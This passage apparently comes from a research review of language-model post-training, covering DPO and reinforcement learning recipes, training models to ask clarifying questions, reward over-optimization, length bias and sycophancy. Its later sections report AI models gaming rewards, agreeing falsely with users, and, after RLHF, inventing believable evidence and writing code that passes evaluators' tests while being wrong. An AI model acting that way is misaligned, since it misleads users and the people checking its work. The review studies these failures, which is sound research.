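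Another advantage is that DPO can learn from responses written by any model. A developer can collect or download one set of comparisons and use it for several models, as researchers have done with UltraFeedback. PPO and GRPO have to generate new responses for every model they train. The drawback is that old responses may be very different from what a new model would write, and offline DPO does worst when they are.

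PPO makes better use of unlabelled prompts. Ivison and colleagues raised their 13-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 46% to 62% by running PPO on prompts from the test's training set with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. But adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mix did not improve overall performance, and weaker reward models judged answers to unfamiliar prompts poorly.

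Semi-online DPO keeps some advantages of both approaches. Between updates, many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for the policy to change. DPO also uses less memory than GRPO because it trains on only two responses per prompt instead of a whole group. For a developer who already has a reward model, semi-online DPO seems a better default than purely offline DPO.

### How published recipes combine the stages

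Developers of open models now often use DPO and reinforcement learning one after the other. Meta's Llama 3 (2024) went through preference training, and its successor, Llama 3.1, was the base for *Tulu 3* (2024), an influential open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tulu 3* lists a released checkpoint after each stage: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from a program's checks rather than a model of people's preferences.

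The institute kept this order for its own models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the final stage consistently improved benchmark results across model sizes. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning for both its main versions: Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how the seven-billion-parameter models were trained. Think went through DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts, using a variant of GRPO with checked rewards and no KL penalty. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint and had a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces. It then went through DPO on about 260,000 pairs, which included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models,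 followed by the same reinforcement learning stage as Think. The institute also released versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mix.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) applied part of this recipe to a different architecture. It added examples of tool use to the first SFT stage and reused the Instruct SFT and DPO data unchanged, a kind of reuse that offline comparisons allow.

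These recipes split the work that InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage did alone. They use DPO to train the model on preferences between whole answers, then reinforcement learning to train it on what a program can check. This last stage can therefore improve how well a model follows explicit instructions such as word limits, but the model must learn implicit intent earlier, from demonstrations and preference pairs. Human judgement also has a less direct role, because some of the preferences now come from AI models.

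Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO with both kinds of reward to test how they interact. They trained the same Llama model on WildChat requests, with the reward model scoring the responses, on mathematics problems with checked answers, or on both in different orders.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Mathematics only | 36.2 | 34.9 | 58.7 |
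| User requests only | 62.8 | 50.4 | 35.0 |
| Mathematics, then user requests | 78.8 | 61.2 | 33.3 |
| User requests, then mathematics | 71.9 | 62.3 | 54.7 |
| Both together | 65.6 | 57.1 | 57.3 |

After the model was trained on user requests alone, the judge preferred its answers much more often, but the model's mathematics score fell by 12 points. Then training it on mathematics problems with checked answers raised that score to 7 points above where it started, and scores on general requests rose further. When the order was reversed, the mathematics gains disappeared. This supports using checked rewards last, as the Tülu and Olmo recipes do, or mixing the two kinds of reward. However, the second stages used far more data than the run on user requests alone, so the rise in the AlpacaEval scores may partly reflect longer training.

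Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that mathematics training improves answers to general requests because AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard include some mathematics and coding questions, where a reward model's score is a poor substitute for checking whether the answer is correct. If so, some of the gain comes from getting answers right rather than from understanding requests better, although a user who asks a mathematical question also wants the right answer.

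### What closed laboratories disclose

Much less is public about the most capable commercial models. OpenAI and Anthropic described their early use of PPO in detail in 2022, and Xu and colleagues name ChatGPT and Claude as the leading successes of that method. Swamy and colleagues, citing technical reports from 2023 and 2024, write that the developers of the most capable models almost always train a reward model and then use online reinforcement learning. Neither statement is good evidence about the models these companies sell now.

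Published documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe the behaviour each company wants, but not how much each training stage contributes to it. To measure that, outsiders would need checkpoints from before and after preference training. The Allen Institute releases such checkpoints, so *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* could compare 13 versions of one Olmo 3 model. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run the same comparison on a current GPT or Claude model.

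## Ambiguous requests: asking, guessing or offering several readings

Someone who writes "Explain this, I'm signing tomorrow" could be a worried customer or a paralegal. A model can guess which, ask, or answer for both. In most RLHF and DPO data, raters judge one reply at a time, which favours guessing.

### Why a question loses to a guess

Suppose 80 of every 100 people who send the contract prompt want a plain explanation and the other 20 want the legal wording. The right answer is worth 1 to a user, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question first subtracts 0.1. A model that always explains in plain words averages 0.8. A model that first replies with "Do you want this in plain words, or are you checking the wording?" averages 0.9.

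Comparisons of single replies don't capture this advantage. A labeller who sees a finished explanation beside a clarifying question will probably pick the explanation, so a reward model trained on such choices gives questions low scores. Reinforcement learning then scores the policy's reply as soon as it ends, before a user could answer. DPO learns the same preference directly from the comparisons. Even Anthropic's crowdworkers, who judged replies to their own requests, had to choose before seeing how the conversation would continue after either reply.

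Asking can also be a mistake. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as

value = best expected outcome after hearing the user's answer − best expected outcome without asking

In the example, this value is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2, which is twice the penalty for asking. If 95 of the 100 people wanted the plain explanation, the value would be 0.05, which is less than the penalty, so asking would leave users worse off on average. A model therefore has to learn when to ask as well as what to ask.

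### Grounding acts before and after preference training

People in conversation continually check or signal that they understand each other, through moves called grounding acts. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) measured how often language models use three of these acts: clarifying questions ("Did you mean...?"), acknowledgements ("I see") and follow-up questions, which ask for more about something already understood.

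Researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, a model read the conversation so far and wrote its own message for that person. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts, such as clarifying questions, in the human and model messages. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. In the emotional-support conversations, GPT-3.5 never asked a clarifying question, while human supporters did so in about 3% of their messages.

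To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with SFT and then with DPO on the UltraFeedback comparisons. They tested ten checkpoints from each stage on the emotional-support conversations. They mainly measured agreement, which is how closely the timing of the model's grounding acts matched the human supporter's. In the table below, 0 is chance agreement and 100 is a perfect match. Agreement did not change with more SFT, but it fell for all three acts during DPO.

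A second set of models, versions of Llama 7B trained on real human feedback, showed a similar decline. Agreement fell by an average of 39.0% after PPO and 42.5% after DPO, and grounding acts became 7.0% and 12.1% less frequent, respectively.

The Mistral results are less simple than the paper's summary, which says that preference training reduces grounding acts.

| Grounding act | Frequency: people | Frequency: SFT | Frequency: DPO | Agreement: SFT | Agreement: DPO |
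|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 18.5 | 15.3 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% | 26.9 | 19.3 |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 12.4 | 9.8 |

After DPO, the share of messages with a grounding act rose from about 33% to 36%. Acknowledgements rose well above the human rate. Clarifying questions roughly doubled, but they were so rare before that the increase could be chance. Only follow-up questions became rarer. However, the acts came at the wrong moments more often. The margins of error for the SFT and DPO agreement scores overlap, so the evidence for a decline in agreement comes from the trend across checkpoints and from the second suite.

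The UltraFeedback data may help explain the decline. Questions appeared in 13.8% of preferred responses and 18.4% of rejected ones, so the comparisons slightly favor responses without questions. However, these figures include questions of every kind, and an AI model supplied the preferences.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from 2023 models playing supporters in emotional conversations, where much of the job is asking questions, whereas someone who pastes in a contract clause mostly wants an answer. Matching one person's choice of when to ask is also a hard test, since even two people agreed with each other at an average of only about 37.5.

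Telling a model to ask more questions did not make it ask them at the right times. When Shaikh and colleagues added such an instruction to GPT-3.5's prompt, follow-up questions rose from 10.8% of messages to 42.3%, far above the human rate. The model also began to ask clarifying questions, but their timing agreed with that of the human supporters slightly less than would be expected by chance.

### Answering every reading at once

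A model can answer each plausible reading of an ambiguous request instead of guessing or asking a question. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a film database for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million. The budget might apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. The paper's model states both readings and writes a database query for each.

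Models seldom ask about an ambiguous request or offer several readings unless they are trained to. When Saparina and Lapata gave Qwen3 4B Instruct ordinary instructions, it neither asked for clarification nor mentioned any ambiguity. They then sampled ten answers to each ambiguous question. The samples included every valid answer for 18.7% of the questions about text passages and for none of the database questions. The model kept making much the same guess, so repeated sampling was a poor way to find out that a question had other readings.

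They trained the model with a variant of GRPO on questions that had one or more reference answers. The model reasons about the question, then lists up to five readings with an answer to each. A program pairs each answer with at most one reference answer and adds up how similar the pairs are. The reward is

- for an ambiguous question, the total similarity divided by the number of reference answers (recall)
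- for a clear question, the total similarity divided by the number of answers the model gave (precision)

A model earns 2/3 if it finds two of the three valid answers to an ambiguous question, and 1/4 if it gives the one valid answer to a clear question along with three wrong ones.

The table compares this training with SFT and with a prompt asking the untrained model to reason and list readings. Full coverage is the share of ambiguous questions for which the model found every reference answer. Abg-CoQA has questions about passages, while Ambrosia and AmbiQT have questions about databases. No model was trained on AmbiQT.

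| Measure | Prompt only | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage, Abg-CoQA | 45.5% | 20.3% | 61.0% |
| Full coverage, Ambrosia | 3.8% | 58.8% | 74.1% |
| Full coverage, AmbiQT | 9.3% | 9.1% | 49.1% |
| Precision on clear questions, Abg-CoQA | 40.6% | 70.6% | 40.7% |
| Precision on clear questions, Ambrosia | 18.8% | 74.7% | 74.7% |

The AmbiQT result is the most impressive. SFT worked well on databases like those in its training data but gave no benefit on unfamiliar ones. Most of what the model learned from reinforcement learning did carry over to them.

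On Abg-CoQA, the reinforcement learning model's better coverage came with extra answers to clear questions. Its answers included the right one for 90.9% of these questions, but its precision on them was only 40.7%, compared with 70.6% for SFT. A user with a clear question would often have to pick the right answer out of a list. This is partly because the recall reward doesn't penalize extra answers, and partly because Saparina and Lapata repeated ambiguous questions in the training data until they outnumbered clear ones three to one. Without this repetition, precision on clear questions rose to 82.1%, but full coverage fell to 15.5%.

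The comparison with SFT is confounded because the reinforcement learning model reasoned before answering, while the SFT model answered immediately, since its datasets contained no examples of reasoning to imitate. When Saparina and Lapata prompted the original, untrained model to list answers to Abg-CoQA questions, letting it reason first raised full coverage from 14.6% to 35.8%. Some of the gap between 20.3% and 61.0% may therefore come from reasoning rather than the reward. The confound matters less for the database tests, where the untrained model also reasoned first and still found every reading for fewer than one question in ten.

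Size alone doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, achieved full coverage on only 16.0% of ambiguous Ambrosia questions with the same prompt and high reasoning effort. The small model had an advantage in this comparison, though, because it had trained on similar questions.

The reward comes from reference answers, with no human comparisons or reward model, so this is not strictly RLHF. But when annotators give different valid answers to a question, the recall reward gives credit for covering each one as a separate reading, instead of averaging them into a single score.

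For the contract prompt, a model could explain the clause plainly and then restate it in legal terms. This would add a few lines but serve both the customer and the paralegal. Lists become unwieldy when a request has many readings, and Saparina and Lapata suggest that questions may then work better. They did not test which format people prefer.

### Rewards that count later turns

Developers can also keep using comparisons but let the conversation continue before judging it. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) calls the results double-turn preferences. As Pranav M R and colleagues describe the method, simulated users who mean different things by the same request answer the model's clarifying question. The preferred question is the one whose answers best help the model work out what each user meant.

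For the contract prompt, one simulated user might be the customer and another the paralegal. "Can you tell me more?" might draw little information from either, while asking whether they want a plain-language explanation or are checking the wording would distinguish them. In question-answering tests, models trained on double-turn preferences did better than models trained on standard single-turn labels. The method can also teach a model when to ask a clarifying question.

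*CollabLLM* (2025) extends the idea to longer conversations. It simulates how a conversation might continue and rewards the model for success at the task, efficient interaction and engagement. In its user study, people working with a writing assistant rated their experience after every three exchanges, which gave them time to see whether a question was useful. The description of a good score mentions useful follow-up questions.

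Training can also reward a clarifying question without following the rest of the conversation. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 25,000 synthetic conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and trains. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored each clarifying question for qualities such as relevance and specificity, and the reward did not depend on whether the booking succeeded.

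| Training | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| SFT | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| DPO | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |

SpeakRL, which used reinforcement learning with the judge's scores, and DPO were practically tied. Each DPO pair contrasted a conversation in which clarification led to success with a version that left out the questions and failed, so the training data already included examples of what asking could achieve.

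Asking questions reduced the number of turns overall in this test, but SpeakRL's reward has no penalty for needless questions, which Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. Replies could lose marks for format if they contained no clarifying question. Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the training conversations and played the user in the tests, so some of the gain may reflect how well the trained model suited Claude's style of conversation.

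### Separate rewards for when and what to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduces CIGAsk, which rewards the two skills separately. It trains on questions that have a reference answer and a label saying whether they are ambiguous. One question is about a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. The policy can ask up to three clarifying questions, and GPT-4o answers them as a user who means 2019.

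The first reward measures how much the user's reply helps:

gain = log P(reference answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(reference answer | conversation without the reply)

Both probabilities come from a frozen reference model. Suppose the policy generates a question about which period the user means, and the reply raises the probability of the correct figure from 0.2 to 0.8. The gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If the policy's question is "Could you provide more context?" and the user merely repeats the original question, the gain is close to zero. Li and colleagues got much worse results when they used the current policy instead of the frozen model, so that the policy was in effect scoring its own questions.

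The second reward depends on whether the policy should have asked a clarifying question. On an ambiguous question, the policy gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for answering without asking. On a clear question, it loses 0.3 for asking and gains nothing for not asking. It also earns a reward for how closely its final answer matches the reference.

PACIFIC is a set of questions about financial tables and text. On it, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with CIGAsk scored 0.795 out of 1 for overlap with the reference answers, compared with 0.581 after supervised fine-tuning. The table compares four versions, all rewarded for their final answers, to show what each added reward contributed.

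| Added rewards | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Helpfulness of the reply only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Whether to ask only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The last row shows that judging the outcome of the whole conversation may not be enough. The policy hardly ever asked for clarification when it was rewarded only for the final answer, even though that reward came after any clarification. This is probably because reinforcement learning had few questions to reinforce. The SFT model it started from had trained on about 1,300 conversations with clarifying questions but never asked one in testing.

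The full version still asks for clarification too often. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so at the rates in the table, roughly six in ten of its requests for clarification were about questions that were already clear. This varies with the model being trained. With the same method, a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so part of the difference could be chance. CIGAsk also needs someone to label the training questions as ambiguous or clear, and real users' requests don't come with those labels.

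### Teaching the same choice with preferences

ACT, the method introduced in *Learning to Clarify* (2024), uses preference pairs to teach a model when to ask a clarifying question. Each pair contrasts asking with answering directly, and asking is preferred if the request is ambiguous, while answering is preferred if it is clear. ACT then trains the model with a version of DPO that also uses the model's own responses. *Learning to Clarify* argues that pairs covering only a single turn are a poor way to teach conversation, so ACT also takes later turns into account during training.

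ACT's reported score on PACIFIC is 0.681, well below CIGAsk's 0.795, but ACT started from a different model, Zephyr-7B. When Li and colleagues applied CIGAsk to Zephyr-7B, it scored 0.709, so matching the starting models removed about three quarters of the gap. The remaining difference is hard to interpret because the two evaluations followed different procedures. Saparina and Lapata also report a higher similarity score than ACT's on Abg-CoQA, 83.0 against 75.1, but again the starting models differed.

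These results and the near tie between SpeakRL and DPO suggest that preference training can teach a model to ask clarifying questions, provided the comparisons show when a question is worthwhile. The tendency to guess seems to come more from judging single replies than from DPO's loss.

### Asking before a long task

A wrong guess wastes more time when a model works for half an hour before the user sees anything. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Saparina and Lapata's method, also called IntentRL, is unrelated.

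Luo and colleagues started with 50 research tasks and made each one vague by removing constraints. They kept the removed constraints as hidden intents and added others based on the rubrics for grading the reports. The first stage of training uses prepared dialogues and rewards the model for questions close in meaning to a hidden intent that should come up next. The second stage adds conversations with a simulated user and penalties for repeated or irrelevant questions. Both stages favour asking one thing at a time.

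With nine questions per request, about 36% of the trained model's questions matched a hidden intent, and together they covered about 27% of the hidden intents. The figures were 18% and 13% for CollabLLM, and 11% and 7% for the clarification step built into OpenAI's deep research agent. Reports by OpenAI's agent scored 36.6 without clarification, 40.3 with its own clarification step, and 44.9 with the information IntentRL had gathered.

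These gains may overstate the benefit to real users. Some hidden intents came from grading rubrics, so a well-chosen question could reveal part of what the graders were looking for. When Luo and colleagues also tested with authentic user profiles, IntentRL led CollabLLM by only 0.05 to 0.23 points, on personalization scores of about 6 to 7.

Asking more questions helped only up to a point. Going from three to nine questions raised the share of hidden intents covered from 14% to 27% and improved the reports, but with twelve questions the reports got worse. The simulated user kept answering for as many turns as the researchers had set. Nine questions may be reasonable before a long research project, but few real users would put up with them before an explanation of a contract clause.

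### Simulated users and real ones

Most of this evidence comes from simulated users. Researchers decide in advance what a simulated user wants, which avoids the gap between user and labeller. But a simulated user usually has a settled intent and cooperates, which may not be true of real people.

The simulated user can also give wrong answers. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model as the user, CIGAsk's answer score dropped from 0.795 to 0.677, and it asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous questions. In eight conversations they checked, the small model gave an answer that fitted its assigned intent only once. In one, it was asked which expense it meant and said research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. A good question that gets a wrong answer earns little reward, so the policy learns to ask less. A seven-billion-parameter simulator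 answered all eight correctly and produced almost the same results as GPT-4o.

The best evidence that training with simulated users carries over to people comes from Pranav M R and colleagues. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, asked questions of a simulated user that had the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

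With the same number of questions, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Training made the model better at asking but didn't help it guess. When the researchers didn't let the models ask anything, the trained model recovered 13.6% of the hidden details and the untrained one 14.8%.

The researchers then tested both models with 76 people, who tried to reproduce a photograph by describing it and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The final images were also closer to the photographs. However, the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, and people read and wrote more in total. The trained model probably needed fewer questions partly because it asked for more in each one.

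Both models kept asking until the person stopped them, so the study tested what to ask rather than when to ask. In simulations where the trained models could decide when to stop, they tended to stop too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question per hidden detail. Training with simulated users who could lose patience did not clearly help with impatient users. Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that real people stop when they feel they have said enough, whereas the simulated users stopped at random.

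The participants also had the photograph in front of them, so they could look up the answer to almost any question. But a customer may not know that their contract has a cancellation deadline. Asking what they want to know wouldn't reveal the deadline, so the model would still have to mention it unprompted.

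## When a higher reward no longer means a better reading of intent

A reward model only estimates what labellers would prefer, and training a policy against it exploits the estimate's errors as well as what it gets right. After enough training, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. This is called over-optimization, and it also happens with DPO.

### How score and quality come apart

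Suppose the better explanations in the comparison data were usually longer, so the reward model learned to score longer responses higher. Response D consists of B, the plain explanation of the renewal clause, plus six paragraphs of general advice about contracts. The reward model gives D a score of 3, but D's real quality is 1, lower than B's 2, because the added advice makes the deadline hard to find. The reference model writes D once in a hundred times, so labellers have probably never compared it with anything.

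The table applies the formula for the ideal policy to scores that are all correct except D's. A, the legal paraphrase, scores 0, and C, the advice to see a lawyer, scores −1.

| Policy | Probability of B | Probability of D | Average score | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 2.13 | 1.75 |
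| β = 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 2.83 | 1.17 |

At first, the policy raises its score mostly by writing B instead of the paraphrase, which is a real improvement. Once it has nearly stopped writing the paraphrase, it can raise its score only by writing D instead of B. A developer who watches only the score sees steady progress throughout.

Tracing this curve with human judges would take a great many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a policy with PPO to raise a proxy's score and scored its responses with the gold model. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the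 proxy's score kept rising.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)
- picking the best of n responses: d(a − bd)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a is the early rate of improvement and b is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a were 1 and b were 0.4, quality would peak at a KL divergence of about 20, with a gain of 1.79, and fall back to its starting level at about 150. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

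Random errors in the proxy's scores would not normally cause such a fall. Some responses score high partly by chance, so selecting for high scores improves quality less than the scores suggest, but under Gao and colleagues' assumptions quality still improves. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, where a pattern the proxy has learned no longer holds. Their example is length, which might indicate quality in every training comparison but stop doing so in much longer answers.

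### What delays the decline

Better reward models help. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and training them on more comparisons generally raised the gold score, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

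A stronger KL penalty had only the effect of stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score, while the penalty raised the proxy score. So the penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak gold score, but in this experiment it didn't raise that peak. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

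Fresh comparisons should raise the peak. If developers split the same total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of b × d × log k. In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the gain at that distance from 1.79 to 4.28. This prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred a policy trained partly on comparisons of newer models' responses, but that experiment didn't measure over-optimization.

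Developers can also combine several reward models and lower the reward where they disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some errors. If raters tended to prefer longer answers, every model may overrate D.

### The same curve in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for over-optimization in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. With weak KL constraints, most runs peaked a quarter of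 the way through the first pass over the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

The smallest model, with one billion parameters, declined almost immediately. The largest, with 6.9 billion, held up better, and it showed little or no decline with IPO. This supports giving the margin a fixed target, as IPO does.

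A policy trained with DPO can also drift towards response D while its loss keeps falling. DPO has no separate reward model that could score D too highly, but its loss barely constrains responses that nobody compared, as the earlier example of a policy favouring C showed.

The decline is also hard to detect during training. For models of a given size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between the win rate and either the loss or how accurately the policy's implicit reward ranked the comparisons. Developers therefore have to generate answers and judge them at several points in training.

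### Longer answers

Labellers have good reasons to prefer many longer answers, which can cover more of a post or explain a clause more fully. But a reward model can learn to favour length itself instead of the qualities that made those answers better. Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers where a short one would have been better. Overlong answers were also users' most common complaint in the conversations with a Chinese assistant described earlier.

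Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in DPO's implicit reward is explained by response length alone. Length explained more in smaller models and when the policy stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity, or one that can't move far from the reference model, relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred responses from rejected ones. If so, a stronger KL penalty could make length a larger part of what the model learns.

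Rafailov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, correcting for length in the loss, with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The corrected model did better on length-adjusted comparisons, but at low KL divergence it did worse than the ordinary DPO model. Its win rate also still rose and fell, so length was evidently not the only shortcut available.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, usually by agreeing with the user. If the customer adds, "So I can cancel whenever I like, right?", a sycophantic model answers yes.

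*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether human preferences encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful. They then used a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Truthfulness also helped, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

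They next tested the preference model behind Claude 2, which scores responses as a reward model does. When a user held a misconception, the model scored a persuasive reply endorsing it above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The sycophantic replies were unusually strong because each was the best of 4,096, but optimization selects for that kind of reply.

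Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with the user is often right. They graded how far the replies in three sets of human comparisons agreed with the user. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, and 1.5 for Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement concerned valid claims, but for invalid moral or interpersonal claims the gap was 23.4 points for Chatbot Arena and −2.3 for Community Alignment. It therefore seems to matter a great deal who gives the feedback and under what instructions.

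Sycophancy also has sources other than preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. A claim placed before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", already swayed the base models. The tendency to give up a correct answer after a bare objection mostly appeared after fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 family, this tendency was strongest after SFT and DPO then reduced it, but in OLMo 2 it increased at every stage. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters and answered with a single letter, so the results may differ in longer conversations.

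### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, for inappropriate agreement, meaning a failure to challenge a claim that needed correcting. They used about 3,300 messages designed to elicit agreement. The rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, so some developers had nearly eliminated the behaviour on this test. On average, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from those who seemed open to it. The messages were synthetic and deliberately difficult, so these are not rates for everyday use.

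Putting a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The increase complicates intent understanding, because a model might also learn from a profile whether the person asking about a contract is a paralegal.

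AI judges can introduce the same bias. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus for a rubric on supportiveness, its rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views". They used GRPO to train a small Llama model on rubrics for 20 such values and, in separate runs, on rubrics for their opposites. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% for the values and 36.9% for their opposites. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to show it. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

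Correcting the reward model has had partial success. Sharma and colleagues made a less sycophantic version of Claude 2's preference model by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation it scored. Replies chosen with this version were more truthful than those chosen with the original. They also compared the original with an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, using each to pick the best of 4,096 replies from a model told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies chosen with the original preference model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge, which could still only choose from what the policy wrote. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend rebalancing comparisons so that agreement isn't preferred where the user needs correcting, but they did not train a model on the rebalanced data.

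*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model to stand its ground can make it worse at changing its answer when it should. Yao and colleagues similarly note that a model that holds its answers more firmly also resists correction when it is wrong. If the model says thirty days and a customer points out that the clause says ninety, the customer needs the model to change its answer.

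### More convincing without being more correct

Even impartial labellers who want the truth can misjudge an answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models learn to exploit these errors during training. One seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. Both were trained with PPO after SFT. The question-answering rewards came from models of human judgement, based on either general preferences from Chatbot Arena or verdicts on this task. The programming reward used only the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check programs.

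People then judged the answers. They had three minutes for each question and up to ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. After the model's training, they approved its answers more often, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers to problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
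|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task verdicts | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the tests people thought of. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but the evaluator caught that it was wrong.

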